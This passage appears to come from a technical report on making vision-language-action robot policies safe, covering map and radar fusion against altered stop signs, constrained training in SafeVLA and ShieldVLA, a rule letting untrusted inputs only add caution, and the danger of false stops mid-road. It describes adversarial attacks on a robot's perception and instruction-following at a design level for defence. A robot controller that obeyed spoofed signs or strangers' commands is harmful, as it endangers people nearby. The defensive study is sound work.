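A map that records stop lines could give the filter the distance it lacks, whatever the sign looks like. But the robot also has to estimate its own position accurately. If its estimate is off by three metres, a line it places 12 metres ahead may be only nine metres away, which is less than the stopping distance. Maps can also be out of date, and they rarely include temporary signs at roadworks.

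A second sensor helps only if the same attack doesn't affect it. If the second sensor is a camera feeding the same image encoder, the model would probably still misread an altered stop sign. Radar can't read the sign, but it can detect an approaching car, which is often the reason a vehicle must stop.

The developer must also choose how to combine the sources. Suppose the camera misses 5% of stop lines, the map misses 2%, and their errors are independent. If either source can make the robot stop, it misses only 0.1% of lines. If both must agree, it misses 6.9%. If an attacker makes the camera miss every line, the robot misses 2% of lines when either source can stop it and all of them when both must agree. However, letting either source stop the robot causes more false stops. If each source reports a non-existent line at 1% of junctions, the robot stops unnecessarily at nearly 2%.

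### Training the policy to respect limits

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, took a different approach and trained safety limits into the policy itself. Their method looks for model weights θ that

maximise J(θ), subject to C(θ) ≤ b

J is the expected reward for completing tasks, C is the expected cost of safety violations, and b is the limit on that cost. The usual way to solve such a problem is to maximise J(θ) − λ(C(θ) − b), where λ is a penalty weight that rises while C(θ) exceeds the limit.

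SafeVLA trained robots in simulated homes to find and fetch objects without collisions, damage to fragile items or contact with dangerous equipment. Across three kinds of task, its robots had a total violation cost 83.58% lower than those trained with FLaRe, an earlier method that rewards only task success, and completed slightly more tasks. On tasks made almost impossible, SafeVLA's average cost was 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe.

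The main experiments varied colours, lighting and materials but included no changes designed to mislead the policy. Changing colours alone raised the violation cost on the fetching task from 8.98 to 15.34. An attacker who searched for the most harmful change would presumably do more damage.

The constraint also limits only an average. Zhang and colleagues set the limit, b, at 20% of FLaRe's violation cost, so training permitted some violations. A policy can meet such a limit and still fail badly in a rare scene, which an attacker can create on purpose. Adding attacked examples to the training data could help, but earlier tests of that approach used the same kinds of sensor attack in training and evaluation.

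*ShieldVLA* (2026) argues that robots trained with penalties often still commit violations or become overly cautious. It trains a separate network to estimate which states are safe, and reports 57% lower violation cost than SafeVLA. The network learns from a vision-language model's safety scores, so it could inherit that model's mistakes about what a scene contains.

### More cautious but never less

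The rule suggested earlier for signs can cover every untrusted input, so that each may make the robot more cautious but never less. If A_trusted is the set of actions that trusted sources permit, and A_1 to A_n are the sets that the untrusted inputs permit, the robot may choose only from

A_allowed = A_trusted ∩ A_1 ∩ … ∩ A_n

An added input can only remove actions from the set of permitted actions. If the authenticated operator's order permits the robot to wait or cross, and an intact stop sign permits it only to wait, the robot waits even if a stranger says "go". An altered sign still defeats the rule unless a map or another trusted source supplies the restriction.

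A strict version of the rule would also cause trouble in ordinary traffic. After stopping, the robot needs trusted evidence that it may move again, such as a wheel sensor confirming the stop and radar showing a clear road. A green light or a police officer waving traffic through legitimately gives permission, but these signals come from the scene, so the developer would have to authenticate them, perhaps through signed radio messages from traffic lights, or ask a remote operator to confirm them.

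The rule also does not prevent false stops, and Liu and colleagues warn that making a robot unavailable at a critical moment can be as serious as making it act dangerously.

Suppose a delivery robot is crossing a road at 1.5 m/s and has three metres left to clear an approaching car's path. The car is 30 metres away and travelling at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. If the robot continues, it is clear in two seconds, after the car has travelled 28 metres. If a false warning makes the robot stop at once, and the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s², the car needs about 34 metres to stop and hits the robot at about 6 m/s.

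"More cautious" therefore has to mean moving to the safest place the robot can reach, which may be the far kerb. A false warning should make the robot wait if it has not yet entered the road, but should not make it stop halfway across. The developer should also be wary of leaving this manoeuvre to the original policy. Hu and colleagues found that after AEGIS steered an arm around an obstacle, the arm was sometimes in a position rarely seen in training, where the policy could behave erratically.
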